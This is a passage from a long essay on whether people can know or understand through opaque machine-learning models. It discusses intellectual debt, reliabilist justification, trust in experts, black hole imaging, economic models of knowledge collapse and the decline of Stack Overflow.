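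Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. They cite online studies in social science as a precedent for the narrowing. When these studies became popular, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour because they were easier to run online. They also cite experiments as evidence for the false sense of understanding. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, although they had no basis for doing so, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew.

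This is a serious difficulty for Zittrain's idea of keeping accounts of intellectual debt, since people won't record something as unexplained if they think they understand it. However, the experiments tested online participants and students, so they don't show how often the illusion misleads scientists who have worked on a problem for years and have rivals looking for mistakes. Readable models can cause the illusion too. Breiman's regressions fit the data almost equally well and each gave a clear explanation, but the explanations conflicted.

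### The reply from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the comparison with drugs to reach the opposite conclusion. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. London thinks they were right to rely on results, because medical theories have a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers had reason to hope that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial, the people who took them had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who didn't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers had reason to expect each of them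 to work.

London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causes are poorly understood. He argues that hospitals should use a model only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, and he calls a general preference for simpler models, without evidence of some offsetting benefit, "a lethal prejudice". His position is close to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil takes a similar position on protecting the public in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), where she advises auditors to test whether an algorithm harms people and to stop trying to explain it. She regards fixing a failure as an engineer's job and concedes that such tests give limited help with it, but the engineer will need to know what went wrong.

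London's cases show how dangerous an untested theory can be, but a tested one can still be useful, as the liver enzyme illustrates. London is also asking whether a doctor should use a model now, while Zittrain is asking what the profession will understand later. A hospital could follow all of London's advice and still accumulate intellectual debt every year.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, challenge London by his own standard, the health of patients. They accept that the comparison with drugs shows a complete ban on opaque models is unjustified. But a doctor has to interpret a prediction and act on it before it can help a patient. In studies of algorithm aversion, experts often reject an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and people are more likely to reject one they find opaque. Suppose an opaque model catches 90 of 100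 cases and doctors act on 60% of its warnings, while a readable model catches 80 and doctors act on 75%. The opaque model then leads to treatment for 54 patients and the readable one for 60.

Those figures are invented, and Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial that compares the two kinds of model on patients' health. They argue only that the less accurate model may sometimes do better. A readable model's accuracy may also fail to benefit patients, because doctors can misread or ignore that model too. They also mention a study of citizens' juries in which people were less inclined to favor explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

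### What a drug trial controls

London's comparison depends on testing models as thoroughly as drugs. In a randomised drug trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the two groups are otherwise alike, and then measure what happens to the patients. Testing the hospital's network on old records can show that it predicts readmission, but not that visiting the patients it selects keeps any of them out of hospital.

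A successful trial of an unexplained painkiller also shows that the drug causes pain relief. Nobody knows how it works, but doctors know they can relieve pain by giving it. They can't tell from a predicted risk what would reduce that risk.

Acting on a model's predictions can distort the evidence of their accuracy. Suppose the network correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of returning to the hospital. Nurses visit all of them, the visits prevent a third of the returns, and 20 patients come back instead of 30. An analyst comparing predictions with outcomes would conclude that the network overestimates risk. If she retrained it on these records, it would predict a risk of about 20% for such patients, which is below the hospital's 25% threshold for visits, and the visits would stop. A trial that withheld visits from a random half would avoid the mistake, since about 15 of the 50 unvisited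 patients would return, matching the 30% prediction, compared with about 10 of the 50 visited ones.

A drug also stays the same after its trial, but a hospital may install a new version of its model, change how staff fill in the records, or start admitting different patients, as with mild heart failure.

London himself asks for most of the missing safeguards, including tests on several data sets, a stated list of approved uses, trials against standard care and audits afterwards. These safeguards are feasible. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or, as usual, by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. This is the kind of evidence London wants, and it makes a good case for using the system, but radiologists can't learn from it what the network detected in the extra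 cases.

### Leads, and regularities with no simple theory

The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm, also writing in 2019, defended using a black box in three situations. The first is when mistakes do little harm, as when software outlines objects in microscope images and saves graduate students weeks of tedious work. The second is when a black box gives the best results available. The third is when it can help researchers find new questions. For example, a network trained on photographs of the retina learned to identify a patient's sex, which no one had known was possible, and researchers began to investigate how male and female eyes differ.

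The retina case directly answers Zittrain, because an unexplained result led people to look for an explanation. That required researchers who could see the result and were curious about it. A company that had found the same pattern while pricing insurance would have had little reason to tell an eye specialist. Holm accepts that a black box can't provide causes or understanding. When she informally asked colleagues in engineering and the physical sciences why they avoided deep learning, most said they didn't know how to interpret the results. That suggests many scientists still wanted explanations, although the publication counts by Méndez Isla and colleagues suggest that fewer now avoid deep learning for this reason.

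David Weinberger, a philosopher and writer on technology, doubts that there is always an explanation to find. He made the case in *Alien knowledge* (2017) and returned to it in an essay for Aeon, *Our world is a black box*. He argues that people like general laws because they are simple enough to use, but that most events depend on countless details affecting one another. A physicist can calculate how long a coin takes to fall, but not exactly, because passing pigeons stir the air. Weinberger imagines a pattern of veins in the eye that predicts arthritis only if 50 other factors have certain values. If machine learning works by tracking such details, its opacity may reflect the world accurately. "Intellectual debt" would then be the wrong name, since no one could ever supply the missing explanation.

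The arthritis example goes too far. Fifty yes-or-no factors have about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and there are only about eight billion people. No model could learn a separate rule for each combination, so one that predicts well on new patients must treat many combinations alike. Weinberger agrees that these models generalise, but claims that their generalisations may be too intricate for people to understand or use. That may be true of some generalisations, but a network's success can't show which ones. A field that stopped looking for simpler rules whenever its best model was opaque would have missed the one-variable formula that Breiman found with his random forest.

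### Experts who cannot explain themselves either

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, accuse critics of opaque algorithms of a double standard. A loan officer may decide in a few seconds because an applicant is well dressed and then offer a respectable reason, yet nobody demands an account of what happened in the officer's brain. Michie's laboratory had similarly found that specialists couldn't put their most complex skills into words. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) summarises, think people object more to opaque algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

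Zerilli and colleagues still want people to have a right to an explanation. They think the explanation should resemble the reasons people give one another, in terms of beliefs and aims, and needn't describe a network's internal workings.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. In everyday terms, the plane's stability software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, but investigators needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which had failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh think people have more responsibility for what software does than for what a judge does, because engineers can inspect and redesign software but nobody can rewire a judge. However, engineers had written the rules that the plane's software followed.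 Someone who inspects a deep network finds its weights, which may not help locate the fault.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people may be just as opaque as networks, but argues that their opacity is less dangerous. Human minds developed slowly and in similar conditions, so people can roughly predict a colleague's hunches. Networks vary with their data and aims, and they change quickly. A network may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to check for, whereas a prejudiced official's biases are likely to be familiar.

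Hill's reply supports closer scrutiny of machines, but professional knowledge also depends on how skills are passed on. Specialists who can't explain how they do their work can still teach it, because apprentices watch them and ask about particular cases. A trainee could study a network's outputs in the same way, though it would take experiments to find out whether she would learn anything.

### Keeping a record of the debt

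Argument can show that answers and explanations serve different purposes, and that strong enough testing justifies using a model nobody understands. These two points are compatible. But argument can't show whether people who have good answers look less hard for reasons, how much skill they lose, or how many regularities have an explanation a person could follow. Better examples won't settle these questions either, since aspirin supports Zittrain's position and London's equally well.

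Zittrain's main proposal is a collective balance sheet that records where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers can decide which to investigate first. This would supply at least some of the missing facts. People can enjoy a pizza topping invented by a model without knowing why it works, but researchers should try to explain a model that recommends medical treatment.

He also proposes that once a data set or algorithm reaches a certain level of public use, its owner should have to place a copy in escrow, where academics could study it. He compares this to patents, which protect an invention in return for the inventor publishing how it works. Escrow would go further than laws that give a person the reasons for a single decision, because researchers could examine the whole system. It would have let outsiders read the search terms behind Google Flu Trends, but it would not make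 the hospital's network any easier to interpret.

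## Philosophical analysis: knowing and understanding through an opaque model

Most people know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because someone told them, and few could say how geologists found out. Understanding is harder to get from someone else's word, because it means grasping how one thing depends on another. A nurse might therefore know from the hospital's model that a patient is likely to return, but not understand why.

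Philosophers ask separately whether people can gain knowledge through an opaque model and whether they can gain understanding, and they haven't agreed on an answer to either question. In the October 2026 encyclopedia entry, Beisbart writes that the epistemology of AI "has yet to become an established philosophical field". Beisbart says only that AlphaFold 2 can "perhaps" also help people understand how proteins fold.

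### Opaque to whom?

Much of this debate starts from a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. For example, a points-based score with a secret formula is opaque to a nurse who uses it, but not essentially opaque, because she could learn the formula if the company published it.

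Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two forms of this ignorance. A person may lack access to the steps, or she may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all in a finite time. A nurse with the network's printed weights has access, but at sixteen days per patient, checking the figures for 5,000 patients would take her about 220 years. Durán and Formanek count such a process as essentially opaque because they take "could never" to cover the ordinary limits of human time and attention.

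The definition is incomplete, because a nurse who checked every step for one patient would still have no reason for the result. Humphreys later named this problem with neural networks representational opacity, as Ratti (2026) recounts in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*.

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher of science, distinguished three levels of transparency in computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule an algorithm follows as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. The points score is functionally transparent to any nurse. But if the record system reads a missing medicine list as zero medicines, a patient loses a point, and only someone who can inspect that run will find out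 why. Engineers may have readable code for the network and a complete log of every run, and still not know the rule it follows.

### Believing a reliable process

Reliabilists answer that the nurse doesn't need the rule, and London's argument from medicine is similar. Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism, compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from such a machine raises the chance that the next will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computers and call it computational reliabilism. In their view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its steps.

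In Goldman's version, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. Durán and Formanek think this can't explain all the effort scientists put into testing their methods, so they also require reasons to believe the process is reliable. They name four sources for these.

| Source | What people check | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the program computes what its designers intended, and whether its results match observation | Analysts test the code and compare predicted with actual returns |
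| Robustness analysis | Whether differently built models agree | A random forest flags the same patients as the network |
| History of successes and failures | How the technique has performed before | Analysts look up how similar networks did elsewhere |
| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists accept the assumptions and find the results plausible | Doctors review the inputs and the odd cases |

The four sources differ in strength. Durán and Formanek rate verification and validation highly because these methods rest on mathematics and measurement. They consider expert knowledge weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic, but they give experts more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. They offer no scale for combining the four sources. Each source also needs its own support, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

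Under computational reliabilism, a hospital doesn't need to know how its network works, but somebody has to know how well it has been tested. If the analysts leave and nobody replaces them, the network may be as accurate as before, but the staff will have lost their reasons for believing it.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the argument to medicine and add an objection to transparency. A program that explains an opaque model is itself an algorithm, so a doctor who trusts its heat map needs some reason to think the map shows what the model did. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't affect the points score, because the nurse reads the score itself. Durán and Jongsma also waver on how much transparency matters, first saying that computational reliabilism does not require it and later calling it necessary but not sufficient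 for establishing that a black box is reliable.

They argue that a reliable algorithm can justify a doctor's belief about risk, but that this belief is only part of what the doctor needs in order to act. Suppose a trustworthy algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both are putting safety first, and the prediction doesn't settle which is right.

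### An accurate model that nobody should believe

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network told the groups apart with an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

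Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because this network classifies them as one. (Durán describes the network as right about 95% of the time, but that figure is an AUC, which is not the share of correct answers.) A reliabilist who looked only at the test results would struggle to explain what is wrong with forming the belief this way. Durán answers that technical performance is one of three types of evidence for reliability. The others are sound scientific practice, including the use of established theory, and acceptance by the relevant communities. Wu and Zhang had no accepted theory connecting the shape of a face to crime.

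The two sets of photographs may also have differed in some way unrelated to crime, such as how often people smiled, and test photographs from the same sources would have shared the difference. Ratti calls such errors shortcuts. For example, a network may sort scans into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information accidentally left in the image. Ordinary test accuracy can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well on the test cases.

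Ratti nevertheless rejects Humphreys's fear that machine learning pushes scientists out of science. Ratti argues that scientists' control comes in degrees, and that it grows the more an instrument is subject to a discipline's standards and the more scientists can trace how it got its result. Opaque networks make results hard to trace, but scientists still control other parts of the work.

### When the data change

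A model's past reliability is a guide to its future reliability only while conditions stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) distinguishes changes in a model's inputs from changes in the labels it has to predict. The inputs change if a hospital starts admitting older patients. If the hospital adopts a policy of treating mild heart failure at home, the labels change too, because patients with the same record become more likely to return.

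Suppose that 20 of every 100 heart failure patients with a predicted risk of 20% came back to hospital before this policy, and that 30 do afterwards. The network still outputs 0.20, which is below the threshold of 0.25, so none of them gets a visit. If ten such patients leave hospital each week, the analysts need ten weeks to collect 100 cases and another thirty days to follow up the last of them. After more than three months, they finally have a result that would occur by chance about once in ninety tries if the true rate were still 20%.

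During those months the nurse has the same test results as before. Durán holds that a process is reliable if it would usually give true results over an appropriate range of cases, whatever its record so far. On that view, her belief stopped being justified on the day the policy began, although nothing she could see on the screen had changed. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) puts the point more gently: reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to use an output, which new information can overturn. But someone has to recognise that the new information is relevant, which is easier with a readable score. With the network, the safe course is to retest it after every change in the hospital, which is possible but slow.

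*Stable but Wrong* (2026) considers a worse case, in which instruments or background conditions drift so slowly that no finite stretch of data reveals the drift. An analysis can then converge on a false value with increasing statistical confidence as data accumulate. Predictions of readmission are less vulnerable because the hospital eventually learns which patients returned. The danger is greatest in sciences where researchers have no independent way to check the result.

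*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a more abrupt failure in cosmology. A model learned from about a million galaxies in 2,000 simulated universes. Given a single galaxy, it could estimate the density of matter in that galaxy's universe to within about 10%. But a model trained on one family of simulations could not do this for galaxies from another. Because the network was opaque, researchers could not easily tell whether it had learned some physics or a quirk of the simulation software.

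Reliability can also be hard to compare. If a nurse and the network disagree, a reliabilist might tell the hospital to believe whichever is right more often. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that which one is right more often depends on the level at which one measures. The network might do better over all patients and the nurse better on patients who live alone. For an 80-year-old who lives alone, both records are relevant, but they support different choices. Philosophers have long raised a version of this objection to reliabilism, called the generality problem.

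### Trusting a model like an expert

People accept opaque judgments from doctors and engineers every day. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that this is rational. A layperson who could neither do the research nor assess the evidence still has good reason to think the expert's belief is better founded than her own.

In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) adapts Hardwig's conditions to set three for relying on opaque AI when the stakes are high: neither people nor transparent models already do the task at the required scale, transparent models could not practically do it, and the opaque model cannot be explained satisfactorily in the time available. Ross points out that many current uses fail these conditions. The hospital's network would also fail, because a five-item score does the job equally well.

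Laypeople can defer safely to experts because experts belong to a community. Universities and professional bodies certify them and can revoke an incompetent doctor's credentials. Independent specialists also check one another, and when most of them agree, outsiders have a fair sign that the shared view is correct. Ross thinks AI could acquire similar support, and cites the standards bodies that have begun to write rules for it. But the arrangements for human experts earned their standing over generations, and AI has no such history. Ross tentatively suggests counting a network's training epochs instead of years. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so a thousand epochs on the same records don't show how the network performs on a new disease or in a new hospital.

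Ross's better suggestion is to build several opaque models with different designs and data, and see whether they agree. The benefit depends on how independent the models' errors are. If three models each misclassify 10% of patients and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong about the same patient in one case in a thousand. If they have learned the same shortcut, all three could be wrong together in as many as one case in ten.

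The comparison also leaves out a difference that matters for professional knowledge. Opacity in Humphreys's sense is relative to a person. A cardiologist's reasoning is opaque to her patient but not to other cardiologists, who can ask what she saw and tell her that she misread it, and the people who certify her know the subject themselves. A deep network's reasoning is opaque even to its makers. A patient who defers to a doctor relies on knowledge that the profession has, but if the whole profession defers to a network, there may be no one who has that knowledge. Koskinen's point about responsibility adds to this, since a network can't answer for a mistake as a doctor can.

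### What stands in the way of understanding

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can understand the world through a model they don't understand. In her view, the obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, and opacity by itself does not limit understanding.

In one of Sullivan's cases, networks that recognise skin cancer from photographs are opaque, but dermatologists have long known that a mole's appearance is connected with disease, so the link is fairly secure. In another, a Stanford network guessed sexual orientation from faces without such support. The missing support was research on faces, hormones and the way people photograph themselves, so publishing the network's weights would not have helped.

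Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak sense of understanding. To explain why something happens, a person needs to know which factors make the difference and how. If those facts are hidden in a network, she can't extract them without understanding the network to some degree. On their view, opacity does limit what scientists can explain with deep learning.

The skin cancer case seems to favour Räz and Beisbart. Most of the understanding came from dermatology, before anyone trained a network. A doctor who uses the network gets more accurate diagnoses, but if it relies on some feature of moles that dermatologists have overlooked, she won't learn what that feature is. Doboszewski and Elder cite a similar argument from cosmology by the philosopher Helen Meskhidze, who holds that machine learning does give cosmologists understanding, but partly because they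 use it alongside simulations that already contain the relevant physics.

Sullivan is still right that seeing how a model works is not enough, as Breiman's readable but conflicting regressions showed. Explaining a phenomenon with a model's help seems to require both evidence linking the model to the phenomenon and some understanding of the patterns the model has learned. Researchers can sometimes provide that understanding afterwards, as when they taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from a game-playing network.

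### Trusting a picture of a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world so that they can resolve as much detail as a single dish the size of the Earth. It samples only a small part of the incoming signal, so many different images fit its data. Astronomers choose among them with algorithms that assume, for example, that the image should be smooth. A mistaken assumption could add a feature to the image that isn't in the sky.

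To guard against this, the astronomers use several imaging methods and vary the settings of each. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, most of the resulting images contained a ring, so they trust the ring. The positions of bright spots on the ring varied with the method, so they treat the spots as artefacts. These methods don't use machine learning, and they are slow. An image of another black hole, M87*, released in 2024, used data from 2018. A planned expansion would extend observations from about a week a year to year-round, so astronomers are considering faster methods based on machine learning.

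Doboszewski and Elder set out when researchers should believe the results of an opaque method. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must track any bias their choices introduce. They must also test the method in a domain other methods have already explored. If they want to use the method beyond that domain, its results must agree with those of independent methods. Where these conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to insist that the method be interpretable.

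Their example is a search for asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers labelled examples to train a network, which then scanned the archive and proposed 2,487 new trails. Scientists checked these and confirmed 1,701, or 68%. Nobody had to know how the network recognised a trail, because the scientists checking its results could recognise one themselves. The whole procedure therefore deserves much more trust than the network alone.

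PRIMO, a machine-learning method that has produced a sharper image of M87*, is harder to check. It does not use a deep network, so in Creel's terms its workings are more transparent than those of its rivals. But it was trained on 30,720 simulated images of black holes, and the simulations have their own problems. When astronomers compared simulations of Sagittarius A* with eleven facts from observation, none matched them all. Six passed at first but failed when the astronomers ran them for longer. The astronomers can't tell whether the fault lies in the physics, a measurement or the numerical methods. Although people wrote these simulations from known equations, Doboszewski and Elder consider their opacity more troubling than that of the networks.

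PRIMO also relies on a mass estimate for M87* that draws on the 2019 image, and it analyses the same 2017 observations, so its agreement with that image is not fully independent evidence. It fills in detail finer than the telescope can resolve. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on that detail, since no other method can yet confirm it. PRIMO's developers published a second version blurred to the telescope's normal resolution.

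So trust here comes from agreement with methods that astronomers have other reasons to believe. This agreement can justify a claim to know that M87* has a ring, but it doesn't explain why the ring looks as it does. Astronomers use the simulations to explain that.

Doboszewski and Elder argue that if people can establish reliability for something as remote as a black hole, they can probably do so in many other fields. That may be too hopeful, because the astronomers who imaged black holes had several methods and could take years to compare them, and a wrong picture would hurt almost nobody. A hospital using one supplier's network has less to compare it with and less time to do so.

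The checks also depend on people keeping the older methods in use. Doboszewski and Elder say that once a new method has been shown to agree with the others, astronomers may need only the option of checking it again. That option exists only as long as some astronomers can still make an image without the network.

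## Economic models of how a community's knowledge grows or collapses

An astronomer who maintains an old imaging method spends her own time on it, but the benefit goes to everyone who may one day need it as a check. Economists call such a benefit to others an externality and expect people to supply too little of it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to a community's knowledge when AI makes this kind of effort less worthwhile. The model gives conditions under which something like Zittrain's forecast of growing intellectual debt would come true.

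Every decision in the model needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as which kinds of patients tend to return to hospital, is useful to the whole community. Context-specific knowledge, such as the fact that a missing ramp delayed one man's discharge, concerns one case. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if the person gets both right.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the remaining error. An estimate counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth, which happens 68% of the time at a precision of 1 and 95% of the time at a precision of 4. Suppose general knowledge has a precision of 4 and a nurse's knowledge of her patient has a precision of 1. She needs both estimates to be right, so she succeeds 65% of the time (0.95 × 0.68). If AI advice raises the precision of her knowledge of the patient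 to 4, her success rate rises to 91%. But if the precision of general knowledge later fell to 0.25, she would succeed only 37% of the time, even with the same advice.

The effort people put into learning produces both private and public knowledge. A nurse who works out why one patient might return learns about him (a private signal) and adds a little to what nurses in general know (a public signal). Her addition is too small to affect her own decisions, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer diagnoses a rare bug to repair her own system. If she writes up the solution on a public website, most of the benefit goes to other people.

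In the basic model, the AI gives advice only about individual cases. This advice replaces the knowledge people were working to acquire, so they put less effort into learning. Each person is right to do so and is better off at first, but the community gains less of the general knowledge that this effort produces as a by-product. A larger stock of general knowledge leads people to put in more effort, because it makes knowledge of a particular case more useful.

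### Why the stock can fall to zero

General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases appear and treatments change. Acemoglu and colleagues represent this by letting the truth drift at random:

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + D

X is the current precision of general knowledge, X′ is its precision in the next period, E is the precision that everyone's effort adds, and D is the drift. If D is 0.05, a community with a precision of 4 must add 1 unit each period to stay there, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. At a precision of 2, it needs to add only 0.22.

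A community that knows less needs less effort to keep what it has. Whether people make that effort depends on how sharply they react to a smaller reward. When X is close to zero, halving it cuts the effort needed to a quarter and the reward for effort to about 71%. Economists measure the reaction by an elasticity, roughly the percentage fall in effort for each 1% fall in the reward. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which people's effort also falls to a quarter. At an elasticity of 2, effort falls only by half, which leaves more than enough. At an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, and with each further halving of X it drops further behind what the community needs.

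Below that line, general knowledge settles at a single positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level, which approaches zero only as accuracy grows without limit. Above the line, a community can stay at a high level of knowledge only if it starts with enough; otherwise its knowledge falls to zero. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed, and past a certain accuracy no amount is enough.

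An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. The paper contains no estimate of the elasticity for any real occupation.

### A toy case

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that social media posts turned this conditional result into a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. They reduce the mechanism to one line:

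G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the stock of general knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and G′ is the stock in the next period. A share δ of the stock goes out of date each period, e is average effort, and λ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort produces.

The following numbers are invented. Let δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1. Effort is e = (1 − a)G and cannot exceed 0.5, where a is the accuracy of AI advice from 0 to 1. People therefore work harder when the community knows more and less hard when the advice is better.

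The stock breaks even at an accuracy of a = 0.5. At a = 0.3, effort is 0.7G, and the stock loses 5% and gains 7% a period, so it grows 2%. If it starts at 0.5, effort reaches its ceiling after about 18 periods, and the stock then rises more and more slowly towards 1. At a = 0.6, effort is only 0.4G, and the stock loses 5% and gains 4% a period, so it shrinks 1% and halves about every 69 periods.

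The decline would be easy to miss. After ten periods at a = 0.6, the stock has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45, and everyone has had better advice in the meantime. The toy case has no tipping point because effort falls in proportion to the stock. In the full model, highly elastic effort falls faster than the stock.

### Limiting the advice, or pooling what people know

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare peaks at a finite level of AI accuracy and falls beyond it. Improving advice that is already good adds little to the success of each decision, but losing general knowledge does more harm when little of it is left.

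If AI is already past the peak, a regulator could improve long-run welfare by adding random noise to its advice. Under the paper's best policy, the regulator first blocks the advice completely until people have rebuilt enough general knowledge to be clear of the tipping point, then allows it back with permanently limited accuracy.

That limit would be hard to set. In very large communities, the ideal accuracy is 1/α times the level at which knowledge collapses, where α describes how steeply the cost of effort rises. An elasticity above 4 means that α is below 1.25, so the ideal is more than 80% of the collapse level. A regulator who overshot the ideal by 25% would cause the collapse. Kallel and El Louadi add that a limit would be politically difficult, because no developer wants to make its product worse and a worldwide limit would need governments to agree on how to measure accuracy. They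 think rules within particular professions are more realistic.

Better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare in the model, because each person's effort then informs more people, and the larger stock of shared knowledge makes further effort more worthwhile. In the toy case, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.15 turns the 1% decline at a = 0.6 into 1% growth. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, lists public forums, professional networks and open repositories as ways to pool knowledge. But the returns diminish quickly, because the AI accuracy a community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge.

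AI could do some of the work of pooling knowledge, with mixed results. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that only combines opinions. Each person starts with one independent piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages her opinion with those of the people she listens to. The AI averages opinions across the population and feeds the result back. If it retrains quickly, it counts opinions it has just influenced as fresh evidence. Above a certain retraining speed, no way of weighting the training data reliably leaves people better informed than they would be without AI across a range of communities. Local systems, each trained on people who know about one subject, do reliably help. Replacing them with a single global system leaves people worse informed about at least one subject. People in this model don't choose how hard to work, so a community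 can lose knowledge this way without anyone working less.

### What the knowledge-collapse model leaves out

Kallel and El Louadi object that the result depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured and which they expect to vary between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable, so they may keep learning however good the advice becomes. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes effort less elastic. If the theory is right, people would stop sharing knowledge mainly in fields where they learn only to get a result and no one checks what they know.

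Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the elasticity by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. But their elasticity is the response of effort to AI's accuracy, while the critical value of 4 applies to the response of effort to its reward, so the two numbers are not comparable. In the toy case, their elasticity is only 1.5 at a = 0.6, yet the stock still shrinks to zero.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model gives everyone the same motives. Real communities include experienced people whose main work is to teach and maintain standards, much as grandmothers in many societies help raise the young. Advice on individual cases does not reduce their reward, because they were not working to get such advice. Even a few of them would keep the stock of knowledge from falling to zero. If they add 0.002 to the stock in the toy example each period, it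 stops falling at 0.2.

That is still a 60% loss from a starting stock of 0.5, and new experts have to be trained. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which firms that automate entry-level work interrupt the passing of skills from experts to novices.

AI could also add to shared knowledge if people used the time it saves to work on new or harder problems and published what they found. Kallel and El Louadi cite studies in which customer-support agents and other professionals worked faster with AI. These studies measured individual productivity, so they don't show whether workers used the saved time this way.

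The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its most vulnerable assumption, and point to AlphaFold's protein structures, which any biologist can use. They extend the law of motion with a term for AI's own contribution. In the toy case, a contribution of 0.006 a period would raise the stock from 0.5 to 0.6 despite the lost effort.

Acemoglu and colleagues examine a version of this in an extension on synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort. They add a fixed amount of precision to general knowledge each period, which they think suits fields where a computer can check the results, such as games, algorithm design and formal proofs. General knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it. That result assumes that AI's discoveries stay constant while its advice improves. The same technical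 progress may increase both, in which case the extension doesn't determine whether general knowledge rises or falls.

AI's accuracy is fixed in the original model's equations. The advice stays accurate but becomes useless once nobody has the general knowledge to apply it. Kallel and El Louadi expect the advice itself to deteriorate as the human knowledge behind it declines, and they treat this as the model's most distinctive prediction. However, evidence that AI advice had not deteriorated would not refute the original model.

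### The evidence from Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took these counts from its public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
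| September 2026 | 969 |

The question counts vary a little with the date of the query. For July 2026, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 1,442, while Cornelißen later found 1,175.

AI can't explain the whole decline, since the monthly count had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were harsh to beginners. PPC Land cites research which found that 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as being closed or getting no reply. The best evidence that AI caused part of the decline is a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, described by Kallel and El Louadi. It compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted, and found a relative drop of about a quarter within six months. No such comparison supports attributing the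 much larger decline since then to AI.

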